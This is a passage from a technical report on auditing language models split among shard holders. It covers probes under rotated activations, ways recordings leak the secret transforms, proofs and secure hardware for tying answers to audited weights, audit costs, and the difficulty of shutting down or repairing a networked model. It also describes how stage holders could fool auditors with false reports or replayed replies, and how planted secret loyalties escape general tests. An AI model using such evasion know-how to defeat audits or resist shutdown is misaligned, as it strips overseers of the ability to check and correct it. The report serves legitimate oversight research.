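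McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found a similar failure in Pythia-70m, a small open language model. The gradient estimates had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects of removing each block. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient over steps between the two states (32 here), reached 0.98. McCann acknowledges that this agreement is almost a mathematical identity. Integrated gradients also take 32 passes per block, more than removing the block and measuring the effect directly. Ordinary gradients are better used to shortlist candidates for patching, though they may miss something important.

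A tester can study the weights directly, without running any prompts, by multiplying the weights that one layer uses to write to the stream by those that a later layer uses to read from it. In the toy model, layer 1 writes with (2, 0) and layer 2 reads with (1, −3), so each unit of layer 1's activation adds 2 to layer 2's. If the layers are in different stages, at least one holder has to reveal some of her weights. Large weights can also have little effect on performance. McCann found two attention heads with weights about as large as those of active heads, but removing either one hardly changed the model's performance.

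### What a transform changes

Suppose the tester has a probe with coefficients (2, −1). On the stream (7, 2), it gives a score of 2 × 7 − 2 = 12. The holders then rotate the stream by a quarter turn, to (−2, 7), and the original probe now gives −11. In general, if the stream *Z* becomes *ZT*, a probe *w* has to become *T*⁻¹*w*. In this example the new probe is (1, 2), which gives a score of 12 again.

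| In the toy model | Before | After the quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| Stream between the layers | (7, 2) | (−2, 7) |
| Probe | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Change that cancels layer 1's contribution | (−6, 0) | (0, −6) |
| Layer 2's reading weights | (1, −3) | (3, 1) |
| Probe score | 12 | 12 |
| Layer 2's activation | 1 | 1 |
| Connection from layer 1 to layer 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient estimate of cancelling layer 1 | −18 | −18 |

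The bottom four rows stay the same only if the tester combines numbers from the same round of transforms. If she adds yesterday's change, (−6, 0), to today's stream, she gets (−8, 7), which is (7, 8) in the old coordinates. The answer flips to "no", by 8 to 7, because she has raised the score for "no" directly, while layer 1's contribution is still there. She might think the experiment worked, since the answer also flipped when she really cancelled that contribution.

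In a stream of 2,048 numbers, a random rotation usually leaves the old probe almost at right angles to the direction it should read, typically with a cosine of about 0.02, so its scores are close to noise. A tester who didn't know about the transform might conclude that the model no longer represents the property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns against this conclusion even for ordinary models. Probes trained in one kind of context ranked true and false answers almost perfectly backwards, while probes trained on mixed contexts ranked them perfectly at the same layer.

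Orthogonal transforms preserve lengths and angles, so every linear probe on the original activations has a counterpart of the same length in the new coordinates. A newly trained probe can therefore recover exactly as much information as before. This remains true if training penalises the sum of squared coefficients, but not if it favours a few non-zero coefficients, because a rotation mixes the coordinates. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that rotation also leaves some standard ways of comparing sets of activations, such as CKA, unaffected.

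A stage holder can avoid the problem by studying what happens inside her stage. Long and colleagues write the computation as Φ(*XU*)*V*, where *X* is the incoming stream, *U* and *V* are weight matrices, and Φ is whatever happens between them. A transform *T* changes *X* to *XT* and *U* to *T*⁻¹*U*, but their product is still *XU*, so nothing inside Φ changes. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same cancellation to compress ordinary models.

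The transforms do not change the queries, keys and values that attention uses in a transformer layer, the attention patterns, or the activations of individual neurons, among other quantities. If a holder finds that neuron 394 responds to deception, that neuron will still respond to deception after any number of transforms. The residual stream does change coordinates, both between layers and within each layer, between attention and the neurons. All this assumes the model uses RMSNorm. Models with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates, need rewriting first, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

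McCann ran the closest test of an autoencoder in the wrong coordinates, comparing nine versions of Pythia-70m trained from different random starting points. At most internal layers, an autoencoder trained on one version reconstructed another version's activations worse than a constant guess would. After McCann used one batch of text to fit a single rotation between each pair of versions, the autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance. Individual features matched less well, with average correlations between 0.25 and 0.44.

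Realignment should work better in an unextractable model, because only the network's coordinates differ between the two dates. McCann's results also need replication. Autoencoders trained separately on different versions had closely matching output directions, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that a random rotation separates the versions.

Florencio and Barton disguised a model by training GPT-2-small with a secretly shuffled vocabulary, then repeated the experiment with John and Mary. The same attention heads mattered as in the ordinary model, but the effects of patching were less concentrated and the later layers contributed more. This overlap is surprising because heads are numbered arbitrarily in a model trained from scratch. The disguise never changed, and because the two models had different training data, the comparison can't isolate its effect.

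### A recording for the auditor can help a thief

McCann fits the rotation with orthogonal Procrustes, which can also be used to carry out the activation attack that Long and colleagues analysed. Suppose an auditor records (7, 2) and (1, 2) on Monday, and the same prompts give (−2, 7) and (−2, 1) on Tuesday. The quarter turn is the only matrix that maps each Monday reading to its Tuesday counterpart. For a stream of 2,048 numbers, she needs 2,048 independent pairs of readings, which about three pages of text could supply.

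A full right to record the stream therefore weakens the protection. An attacker could use the auditor's recordings to join stages she had collected on different dates. Anyone who obtains even one recording can send the same prompts later, record the stream at the same boundary and work out the transform by comparing the two recordings.

The auditor's findings can leak the transform too. If she trains a probe for the same property on two dates, the two sets of coefficients give roughly one matching pair. A few probes reveal little, but an autoencoder with tens of thousands of features, published in both sets of coordinates, could reveal the whole transform.

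Long and colleagues rely on varied inputs to prevent matching pairs, but many AI services put the same instructions at the start of every conversation. In a model that processes text from left to right, the stream for those opening tokens doesn't depend on what comes later, so it is the same in every conversation apart from the transform. Standing instructions of 2,048 tokens might give an attacker all the pairs she needs, and shorter ones would give her some. If this is right, the scheme has this weakness even without an audit, and networks that use it should avoid long fixed instructions.

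### Ways round the conflict

The tester could finish a patching experiment before the next transform. If the stream has 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, 480 runs of 15 tokens send about 59 megabytes across each boundary, which takes about five seconds at 100 megabits per second. The patches are valid because both runs use the same coordinates. Training a probe is harder because the connection can carry only about 46,000 tokens in 30 seconds, enough for 900 examples of 50 tokens each. Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more data and found that more examples gave better results.

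The tester would also have no time to look at a result and choose the next experiment. The network could give her time by stopping the transforms for an hour, if it admitted no machines and moved none between stages. An attacker would then gain no new stages during the pause, but the network couldn't replace machines that dropped out. At the end, the tester should delete the raw activations, which means nobody could later check her analysis against them.

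Another option is to keep a fixed set of coordinates in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The participants at each boundary would send every transform to the TEE, which would multiply them together. The TEE could then convert any new recording back to the original coordinates and run the tester's old probes and autoencoders on it, so she could follow the same features for months.

The stored product is dangerous, however, because anyone who has it can exactly undo the transforms, as Long and colleagues point out. A thief who took it from the TEE would get no weights, but stages collected on different dates would fit together as if the network had never used transforms. The tester also has to trust the TEE and assume that the participants sent the right transforms, though she can check the transforms by repeating prompts whose scores she already knows.

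Returning only aggregate scores protects the transforms better. If the holders update a probe correctly, it gives the same scores on both dates, so a tester can't learn anything from the scores about the rotation between those dates. She could still run the tests by von Klinski and colleagues, because those tests need only the probe's scores. But she would have more trouble finding an unanticipated source of error, because she couldn't look at the activations behind a surprising score.

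Dot products would give her more to explore. The dot product of (7, 2) and (1, 2) is 11, and it is still 11 after both are rotated to (−2, 7) and (−2, 1). From the dot products between all her examples, she could train a linear probe or group similar prompts. But a complete table of dot products determines the streams except for their orientation, so the network should treat it as a raw recording when counting how much information leaves.

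The stage holders could also run the tools themselves. In effect, a probe at the start of a stage is one more column of *U*, so the holder can multiply it by *T*⁻¹ along with the rest of the matrix at each round. In the toy model, the probe would go from (2, −1) to (1, 2), and then to (2, 1) after the second transform in the earlier example. The score would stay at 12. The same update works for an autoencoder's encoder, and the decoder changes with the stream. A holder could therefore train an autoencoder over many rounds, as long as she used a compatible optimiser such as Muon.

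This looks like the best choice for most audits. It allows large training sets and long-term monitoring without releasing raw activations, and tools that read neurons or attention patterns need no updates. However, the evidence is a report from someone who may lose income if the result is bad.

### Catching a false report

When a tester compares reports from several copies of a stage, the copies need to use the same coordinates. Long and colleagues assume they do when calculating extraction odds. If the copies use different coordinates, the tester can still compare neuron activations, attention patterns and correctly updated probe scores.

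Unaltered copies of a model can give slightly different results because computers round, and different machines may add the same numbers in a different order. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, although the model always chose its most likely token. They compress activations into short fingerprints with a random projection and compare them with those from a trusted copy. Two tokens were enough to distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the proper version almost perfectly.

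A holder who wants to hide one property can make a much smaller change. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, removing one direction typically changes the stream by about 1.6% of its length. Suppose honest holders' copies differ by 1% because of rounding, spread evenly over all directions. The change would be hard to see in the overall difference, but in the direction the probe reads, it would be about a hundred times as large as the rounding error. The tester should therefore compare probe scores as well as fingerprints.

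*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Pluralis developed for training. Trusted machines between the stages compare each participant's activations and gradients with a running average. The method assumes that fewer than half of the participants in each stage are malicious. In a test on a model with about 4 billion parameters, it caught 69% of the attackers, and training still ended with nearly the normal loss. Small manipulations often escaped detection. They do little damage in training, but in an audit a small change could hide what the tester is looking for.

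The running average matters when every copy processes different text. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared participants only with the current average in one test, 77% of those they flagged were honest. In an unextractable model, the trusted machines would also have to rotate the running average at every transform. An auditor doesn't need an average, because she can send the same prompt to every copy.

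When copies disagree, the auditor has to find out which one is right. A majority vote works only if most holders are honest. If each of ten holders independently lies with probability 0.3, the honest ones fail to outnumber the liars 15% of the time. With eight such stages, the chance that this happens in at least one stage is 73%.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) requires only one honest copy of each stage. A referee finds the first operation on which two copies disagree and recomputes only that operation. With the same numbers, the chance that some stage has no honest copy is about 5 in 100,000. Honest machines must produce exactly the same digits, and the software that ensures this slowed a one-billion-parameter Llama model by about 60%. In an unextractable model, the referee might also need to see the disputed weight matrix, so each dispute could reveal a small part of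 the model.

Checking a random sample of answers takes less work than checking all of them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run that could check a random sample of its participants' work and penalise invalid results. This deters people who would have to cheat many times. But if the tester checks a random 5% of the answers, a holder who wants to hide a single damning answer has a 95% chance of escaping. The tester should therefore check every answer that her conclusion depends on.

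An auditor could join the network and run an honest copy of each stage, so that the copies of a stage could not all give the same false report. But she would then hold the complete model, so several independent auditors would have to divide the stages among themselves.

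## Tying the result to the model in use and getting faults repaired

The results of even a thorough audit may not apply to the model people use. A provider might submit a cautious model for the audit and then serve a cheaper or less careful one, or deploy the wrong file by mistake. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that a customer who receives only text can't tell which model wrote it, whether the provider rounded the weights more than advertised, or whether the answer stopped early. In a network of shard holders, the holder of a single stage could change the model by quietly altering her own layers.

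### Fingerprints for weights that keep changing

The usual way to tie a result to the model in use is a hash, the short fingerprint that attestation also relies on. The auditor publishes a hash of the weights she tested along with the score. Anyone who can later read the weights in use can hash them and check for a match. The holders of an ordinary pipeline can do this without assembling the model, because each can hash her own stage. All copies of a stage should give the same hash.

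Checking the weights against published hashes fails for an unextractable model. The transforms change the weights every 30 seconds without changing the model's behavior, so the hashes soon stop matching, and a mismatch no longer shows that anyone has tampered with the weights.

A fingerprint could instead use quantities that the transforms don't change. In the earlier example, with the matrices *V* and *U* on either side of a boundary, suppose the tester picks the numbers (1, 1). The holder after the boundary multiplies *U* by this pair and passes back the result, (3, −2). The holder before the boundary multiplies *V* by (3, −2) and gets (3, 7). The intermediate pair becomes (2, 3) after the first transform and (3, 2) after the second, but the final answer is still (3, 7). If someone combines the original *V* with the latest *U*, the answer changes to (3, 11).

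The auditor could record the answers to many random test vectors during the audit, then repeat a different test at each later check and compare the answers, allowing for rounding. She should limit how many tests she repeats, because each repeat creates another matching pair that could leak the transform. Nobody appears to have tried this. Like ordinary hashes, this method could also miss a holder who keeps the audited weights on disk to pass the checks but uses different ones to answer users. Stronger evidence has to cover the answers users receive.

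### Linking each answer to a score

Schnabl and colleagues designed the last stage of their audit protocol to do this with a trusted execution environment (TEE):

1. A new TEE downloads the signed audit statements from a public log and includes them in its own attestation.
2. The provider loads the model. The TEE computes the model's hash and stops if it differs from the audited one.
3. The user sends an encrypted prompt, and the TEE runs the model on it.
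4. The user receives the answer with a signed statement linking the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

A user who gets a dangerous answer from a model that scored well in its audit can take this statement to a regulator as evidence that it missed something. Schnabl and colleagues also imagine the operator of a self-driving car proving in court that the model driving at the time of an accident was the audited one.

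The statement does not show that the audit was done well. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) similarly notes that attestation can show which model and scoring rules processed a grant proposal, but not that the score was fair. Bicakci's signed record also covers the prompt template, since the same weights can behave very differently under different instructions. A record for a chat service should likewise cover its standing instructions and filters.

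If one TEE holds the whole model, a network could use this protocol as it stands. If each holder runs a separate TEE, each TEE could check the hash of its own shard. For an unextractable model, the TEEs would also have to apply every transform themselves and sign a statement that the new shard came from the old one. These statements would link the audited weights to the current ones, but anyone with a stolen attestation key could forge one.

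### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody ran a computation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers in it. It starts with a commitment, which is in effect a hash of the weights mixed with random data. The commitment hides the weights but prevents their owner from changing them later without detection.

The prover turns each step of the computation into equations. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) gives an equation for rounding. To prove that *a* divided by *c* rounds to *b*, the prover has to show that 2*a* + *c* = 2*cb* + *r*, where *r* is at least 0 and less than 2*c*. For 17 divided by 5, the correct answer of 3 gives 39 = 30 + 9, and 9 is within the limit of 10. An answer of 4 would need an *r* of −1, which is below 0. The cryptography convinces a verifier that all such equations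 hold without revealing the numbers in them.

Their system, ZKAudit, covers both training and the audit:

1. The trainer commits to the training data and uses public random numbers to fix the order of the examples.
2. She proves that she carried out each training step correctly, and commits to the final weights.
3. A user chooses a test to run on the weights or the data.
4. The trainer runs it and publishes the result, with a proof that she used the weights and data she committed to.

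The models were small. One was a film recommender and the others were versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights in its standard size. Proving one training step on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision, but checking the proof took 10 milliseconds. It cost $0.42 to estimate roughly whether the recommender ranked a film unfairly low, and $10.59 to estimate it more precisely. Checking a set of 1,020 flower photographs for copyrighted images cost $108. The most expensive audit, which trained the recommender twice to see how a change would affect it, cost $8,456.

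ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, which hardly matters for a public network. It also can't detect data poisoned before the trainer committed to it.

Proofs have since become practical for much larger models. In April 2026, Bicakci still judged that they required far too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, Solberg had proved runs of a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, a system for a model with 400 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extended proofs of training to language models.

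| System | What the proof covers | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training step on one image, MobileNet v2 | 48–328 s |
| zkLLM | One run of Llama-2-7B | 388 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 512 tokens of training, 13-billion-parameter model | 131 s, plus time to commit to the weights |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B | 93 s |
| FlashProve | 24 passages of 1,024 tokens, Llama 4 Maverick | About 220 s |

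These times come from different hardware, which affects them greatly. On ordinary processors, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) still reports 526 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large.

A provider can prove a small sample of its answers instead of all of them. A Sable proof takes up to 50 times as long as generating the answer, so proving one answer in a thousand would add up to about 5% to the computation. Suppose a provider uses a substitute model for 1% of its answers. If customers pick 300 answers at random after receiving them and demand proofs, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution.

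Sampling helps much less with training. At the rate in the table, proving all 500 billion tokens that Pluralis-8B trained on would take about 4,000 years on the same hardware, so any proof would have to leave out nearly all of the training.

Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the random choice of words and the decision to stop. By default, FlashProve checks only one token and does not detect that a reply has been cut short. Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, that version's most likely next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. A score for the original might not apply to this version, so an auditor should test the version that the provider will prove and serve.

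Unlike FlashProve, Sable doesn't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a private model's weights, which would take two weeks at one proof a minute. That makes Sable unsuitable for a model whose value depends on nobody having a copy.

ZKAudit also assumes that one prover knows all the weights. Separate proofs for each part of the model would suit a pipeline better. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a proof of under 4 kilobytes for each attention or feed-forward block, though its tests used very small blocks. A stage holder could prove that her committed weights turned one committed stream into another, and the next holder's proof would have to start from that second commitment. In an unextractable model, the holders would also need to prove that each new set of weights differs from the last only by transforms that cancel out, and nobody appears to have built this.

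### Receipts for a secret-shared model

Holders of secret shares also change their numbers from time to time so that shares stolen earlier become useless. Ada might add 100 to her 731 while Ben subtracts 100 from his 273, which leaves the weight at 4. A commitment therefore has to cover the weight rather than the shares, and the holders need to check it without revealing the weight to one another.

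Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, built a check of this kind into a system called Arc. One of their examples is a group of banks that train a credit model together without sharing customer data. Arc works as follows:

1. At the end of training, the participants sign a receipt containing commitments to the datasets and the model.
2. When a client gets an answer, she receives this receipt with commitments to her question and the answer added.
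3. If she later doubts the answer, she presents the receipt and requests an audit from an approved list, such as a search for the training data that influenced the answer.
4. The data and model owners enter their secrets again. The computing machines use secure multi-party computation (MPC) to check these against the commitments, and then run the audit.

The client keeps the receipt, so the machines don't have to stay connected between training and a possible audit years later. Lycklama and colleagues report that their check is up to 10,000 times as fast as the alternatives they tested. Like the other methods here, it proves only consistency, so an owner who entered misleading data at the start can pass by entering the same data again.

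Arc also identifies anyone who blocks an audit. That deters a regulated bank, but it does much less to deter an anonymous participant who can leave and rejoin under another name. Lycklama and colleagues built a version in which the model's owners receive the whole model after training. They mention a variant in which the owners would keep only shares, as a model with no single holder requires, but left it out because storing and renewing shares for years would complicate the system.

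### Asking the same secret questions again

An auditor can still compare answers without any cooperation. During the audit, she records the model's replies to a set of secret prompts. Later she sends the same prompts from an ordinary account. The transforms don't affect this test, and it covers the filters and instructions as well as the weights.

Even an unchanged model won't always give identical replies. Suppose 4 of 400 replies normally change, as happened when Li and colleagues used a different processor, and a substitute model would change about 20. If the auditor reports a substitution when 11 or more replies change, she will wrongly report an unchanged model about 0.3% of the time and miss the substitute about 1% of the time. This assumes the service lets her switch off random word choice. Otherwise she has to compare how often different replies occur, which takes many more queries.

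The test is much worse at detecting a narrow change. The secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted appeared only with certain users and one politician, so 400 general prompts would almost certainly miss them. In a pipeline, the prompts also stop being secret once the holder of the first stage has seen them, so she could save the audited replies and return them when the same prompts reappear. The auditor can mix in new prompts on the same subjects and compare failure rates, but this is less precise.

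### When a finding expires

None of these methods prevents further training. Commitments and proofs can reveal that the weights have changed since the audit, but they can't show whether the change was harmless. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They also recommend automated monitoring of the model's behaviour between audits. For a network that keeps training, a finding could name the training step and software version it applies to, and a new audit would be due after a set number of steps.

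In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss chips that could report how much computation their owners use for training. These reports might expose a large undeclared training run, but would be less useful for detecting fine-tuning on a few examples. Volunteers' consumer graphics cards would also need the mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues say much of the technology needs further research.

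### Who can agree to an audit, a repair or a shutdown

A company can authorise an audit, retrain its model and switch it off. In a pipeline network, an audit needs only one willing holder from each stage, but a shutdown needs all the holders of any one stage to agree. The table assumes eight stages, with ten holders per stage who decide independently.

| Chance that each holder agrees | Chance of enough holders for an audit | Chance of enough holders for a shutdown |
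|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 99% | 0.8% |
| 80% | Almost 100% | 60% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 97% |

A network could therefore easily find a dangerous fault and be unable to act on it. The real odds of a shutdown are probably lower than these, because the network is designed to replace machines that leave.

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, calls this the most significant long-term risk of the approach. Participants have a reason to stay while a model earns them income, and stopping it would require newcomers to turn down that income too. During training, outsiders could spend heavily to join the run and ruin it with false gradients. But this becomes less effective as the network gets better at verifying participants' work, which an auditor also needs. Long suggests that physically disrupting communications might then be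 the only option. False gradients would also have no effect on a model that has finished training.

Repair is harder than an audit or a shutdown. Suppose three of the ten holders of each of the eight stages install corrected weights, and the network picks a copy of each stage at random. Only 0.007% of requests would pass through eight corrected stages, and 6% would pass through eight old ones. The other 94% would pass through a mixture of old and corrected stages that nobody has tested. The network needs to route requests by version, and somebody has to decide when to retire the old version.

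If a repair needs the votes of two-thirds of the participants, just over a third can block it. Lowering the threshold to half makes it easier to approve repairs, but also to remove safety training for profit.

Long sees the need for agreement as a safeguard, since one person can strip the safety training from an openly published model, but many participants would have to cooperate to do so in a network. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because a private group with one holder from each stage (eight people in this example) can fine-tune its own copy without asking the others.

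The other arrangements have better ways to shut the model down. A model held in secret shares stops when too few holders are willing to compute with it. If six of eleven are needed, any six can stop it by refusing. If a TEE needs an outside key to start, whoever controls that key can stop it. Both arrangements also make extortion possible, since the same people can threaten to halt a useful service.

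Publishing a finding may be easier in a public network than in a company. An auditor who only buys queries needs nobody's approval, and no owner can redact her report. However, security researchers usually report a serious flaw privately and give the developer time to fix it before publishing. If nobody can fix the flaw, publishing a method for bypassing the model's safeguards mainly helps people who want to bypass them.

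### Monitoring by people who earn from the model

Long and colleagues suggest two remedies. Public metrics would help an outside auditor notice sudden changes, if she can check them. Joint monitoring by a diverse group of participants is less convincing because the participants all share in the revenue, whatever their country or profession. If a thousand participants split $1 million a month equally, and a repair would drive away a tenth of the users, each participant would lose $100 a month, while most of the benefit would go to people outside the network.

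A network could give some votes to outsiders who earn nothing from it. It could also require participants to deposit money that they would lose if they obstructed an audit. Long describes such deposits as a way to discourage false work during training. The network could also let a small minority pause the model for a few days but require a large majority to change it. These rules need to be in the software from the start, because participants who already earn income from the model have little reason to accept them later. Even then, the holders of an ordinary pipeline could ignore a pause, as they could any other vote.

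### Duties written for an identifiable developer

Existing audit duties depend on somebody being in charge. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, reports an accord between the White House and SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. A network of shard holders has no board to arrange such a review, and it hasn't signed the accord.

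The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider". Article 3 defines this as a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can request access to such a model and order its provider to restrict or withdraw it.

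The definition doesn't require the provider to hold the weights, so splitting a model wouldn't by itself remove the duties. For Pluralis-8B, the obvious candidate for provider is Pluralis, which designed the run and kept the first and last stages to itself. A company that sells access to a network's model under its own brand would also seem to fit the definition. It is harder to identify the provider of a model whose founders have left and whose users pay the participants directly through software. Each participant helped to develop the model, but none could carry out the provider's duties alone. No regulator appears to have ruled on such a case.

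The question isn't urgent for the Act's strictest duties, which are presumed to apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Pluralis-8B took about 2.4 × 10^22, roughly 1/400 of that threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

Even with a responsible company, an auditor would have to adapt her work to a network. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a developer's safety and security claims against evidence that includes the model's internals, training records, use of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. A public network could supply some of this more readily than a company, since its code, data and votes may already be open. It would first have to publish a safety policy so that the auditor had claims to check. It could also pay her automatically from its revenue, which might make her more independent than an auditor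 whom the audited company chooses and pays. Somebody would still have to select her.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They say the highest, at which auditors can rule out serious deception by the organisation they are auditing, is not yet feasible. In a network, proofs that tie each answer to committed weights would remove one opportunity for deception, but they would not rule out an altered private copy that never answers a public query.

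## What the same audit costs under each arrangement

Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 prompts to a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, generates 200 tokens in reply to each, and applies one linear probe to every generated token. She needs 2 million generated tokens and 2 million probe scores.

Running the audit's 2 million tokens through Llama-3.1-8B on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) would take about 2.75 hours and cost $2.40. This estimate uses the speed Schnabl and colleagues got on an Nvidia L40S, 202 tokens per second, and their price of $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. The probe adds almost nothing to the time or cost, because it needs 4,096 multiplications per token while the model needs about 8 billion.

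### The computing bill

This table applies published speeds and slowdowns to the same 2 million tokens. For secure multi-party computation (MPC), the costs cover only data transfer.

| Arrangement | Published figure | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU | 202 tokens per second | 2.75 hours | $2.40 |
| Structured access, probe built into the serving software | 1.2% more time per token | 2.8 hours | $2.43 |
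| Structured access through NNsight | 154% more time per token | 7 hours | $6.10 |
| TEE with a GPU | 4–39% less throughput | 2.9–4.5 hours | Under $50 |
| TEE without a GPU | 1.84 tokens per second | 12.6 days | $116 |
| Pipeline with changing transforms | 6 tokens per second, plus a 3% delay | 4 days | No published price |
| MPC with PUMA, advertised speed | 5 minutes per token | 19 years | About $80,000 |
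| MPC with PUMA, measured speed | 164 seconds per extra token | 10 years | About $80,000 |
| MPC with Sigma, keys ready | 23 seconds per pass | 1.5 years | About $10 million |
| MPC with FuseFSS, keys ready | 8.9 seconds per pass | 7 months | About $5 million |

The structured access figures come from tests in which Blum and colleagues changed one layer's activations. Reading a probe should take no longer.

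Chrapek and colleagues note that Nvidia offers protected mode only on its top data-centre processors, so the auditor can't use an L40S in a TEE. The table assumes that she pays $10 an hour for a processor no faster than the L40S. This is pessimistic, because the B200 that Asad and Grunseid tested, serving eight requests at once, would finish the job in about 19 minutes without protection and 28 minutes with it.

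The 12.6-day figure for a TEE without a GPU comes from a four-core machine running a 4-bit version of the model. Better processors narrow the gap. *SpliTEE* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model ran 14 times slower in an Intel TEE than on an unprotected GPU. On the same processor without protection, it ran 13 times slower than on the GPU, so almost all of the delay came from the lack of a GPU. At 14 times slower, the audit would take 39 hours.

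Nobody appears to have timed an unextractable model of this size on a real network. The speed in the pipeline row comes from Petals, which was running a model about nine times as large, and the 3% delay comes from the estimate by Long and colleagues. The row also assumes that the network produces one answer at a time. If it could produce 32 at once without slowing down, the audit would take three hours. If a stage holder computed the probe scores, they would come to only a few megabytes. Sending the auditor the raw residual stream from one boundary would transfer 16 gigabytes, which would take 22 minutes at 100 megabits per second and expose far more than the scores would.

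### Finding a fair figure for MPC

Even at the speed that Dong and colleagues measured, PUMA would need about 10 years for this audit.

Several faster results either aren't safe or don't apply to secret weights. *PermLLM* (2024) reports about 3 seconds per token for a model with 6 billion parameters, which would cut the audit to 69 days. But it shuffles activations instead of fully hiding them, and Ritual's *Cascade* describes an attack that recovers the whole prompt from them. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) reports a protocol 11 to 14 times as fast as Sigma, but it is for models with public weights.

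The Sigma runs by Gupta and colleagues did hide the weights, and the FuseFSS runs probably did too, so the table's estimates of 1.5 years and seven months are fairer.

Both figures leave out the delivery of the one-time keys. With Sigma, the audit would use 510 million gigabytes of keys, far too much to store in advance. Delivering them over Sigma's test network would make the audit take roughly 14 years. A faster connection could bring this back towards 1.5 years, but it wouldn't reduce the amount of data. At Amazon's price of $0.02 per gigabyte, which *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) uses, the keys alone would cost about $10 million.

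The Sigma paper's measurements show the same problem on a much smaller model, BERT-Base. Over a local network, Sigma took 2.3 seconds per input with its keys ready and 24 seconds including preparation. An older method that needs far less preparation took 9.1 seconds in total. Sigma is therefore a good choice for an occasional urgent query but a poor one for a continuous audit.

Figures from Huang and colleagues imply that processing many prompts together would raise Sigma's output by about 15% on a local network like the one behind its 23 seconds. They found that batches of 128 raised its output on BERT-Base 25-fold, or 6.4-fold with preparation included. But they measured that gain over a connection with a 70-millisecond round trip, where batching hides the waiting, so the 1.5 years can't simply be divided by 25. Batching does let the share holders keep their machines in different cities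 with little loss of speed, so no single data centre has to hold every share.

The real cost could be lower if the holders saved their work between tokens, as ordinary servers do. The figures for Sigma and FuseFSS assume a full run over the prompt for every new token. Of the keys that Ma and colleagues report for LLaMA-3.1-8B, only about 1.6 gigabytes per token depend on the prompt's length. If the holders could reuse the fixed part and process only the newest token, the keys would come to at least 3.2 million gigabytes and cost about $64,000. This is a rough lower estimate that doesn't come from a working system.

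Longer prompts take more time. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) estimates that Sigma would need about six and a half minutes to produce the first token after a 1,024-token prompt. Zhao and Fang's system, described in *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (2026), took 194 seconds to produce one Llama2-7B token after a 512-token prompt, compared with 429 seconds for the system they improved. They noticed that a few tokens, such as full stops and line breaks, produce much larger activations than the rest, so the cryptography must handle a very wide range of numbers. Placing those tokens before the prompt confines the extreme values to a part that the provider can compute in advance.

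Zhao and Fang also ran Mixtral 8x7B in 668 seconds. It has about 47 billion parameters, well above the 13 billion that Das and colleagues gave as the largest model run with full cryptographic protection. However, somebody first has to run the model normally to find the troublesome tokens. A provider can do that in minutes, but the holders of a model that exists only in shares would need a different method.

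The probe is still the cheap part. With public coefficients, each share holder would send 16 megabytes over the whole audit.

### When people cost more than computers

The ordinary GPU bill of $2.40 would pay for 86 seconds of a person's time at $100 an hour, so almost any discussion of the audit costs more than running it.

Suppose two people each spend eight hours reviewing the code, two lawyers each spend ten hours on the agreement, and eight stage holders each spend two hours checking the software before they consent. That is 52 hours, or $5,200 at the same rate of $100 an hour. The hours are invented, but they would have to be about a hundred times too high for a TEE with a GPU to cost more than the people. On the ordinary GPU, $5,200 would pay for 4.3 billion tokens, or more than 2,000 of these audits. MPC is the only arrangement in which computing clearly costs more than people's time.

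How often people have to agree affects the cost more than how many tokens they approve. If six people had to repeat the 27 minutes of discussion and setup from the 2024 pilot for each of 50 revisions, they would spend 135 hours and $13,500. Approving a program once avoids most of this. Each time the parties reuse the same software, the review cost per audit also falls.

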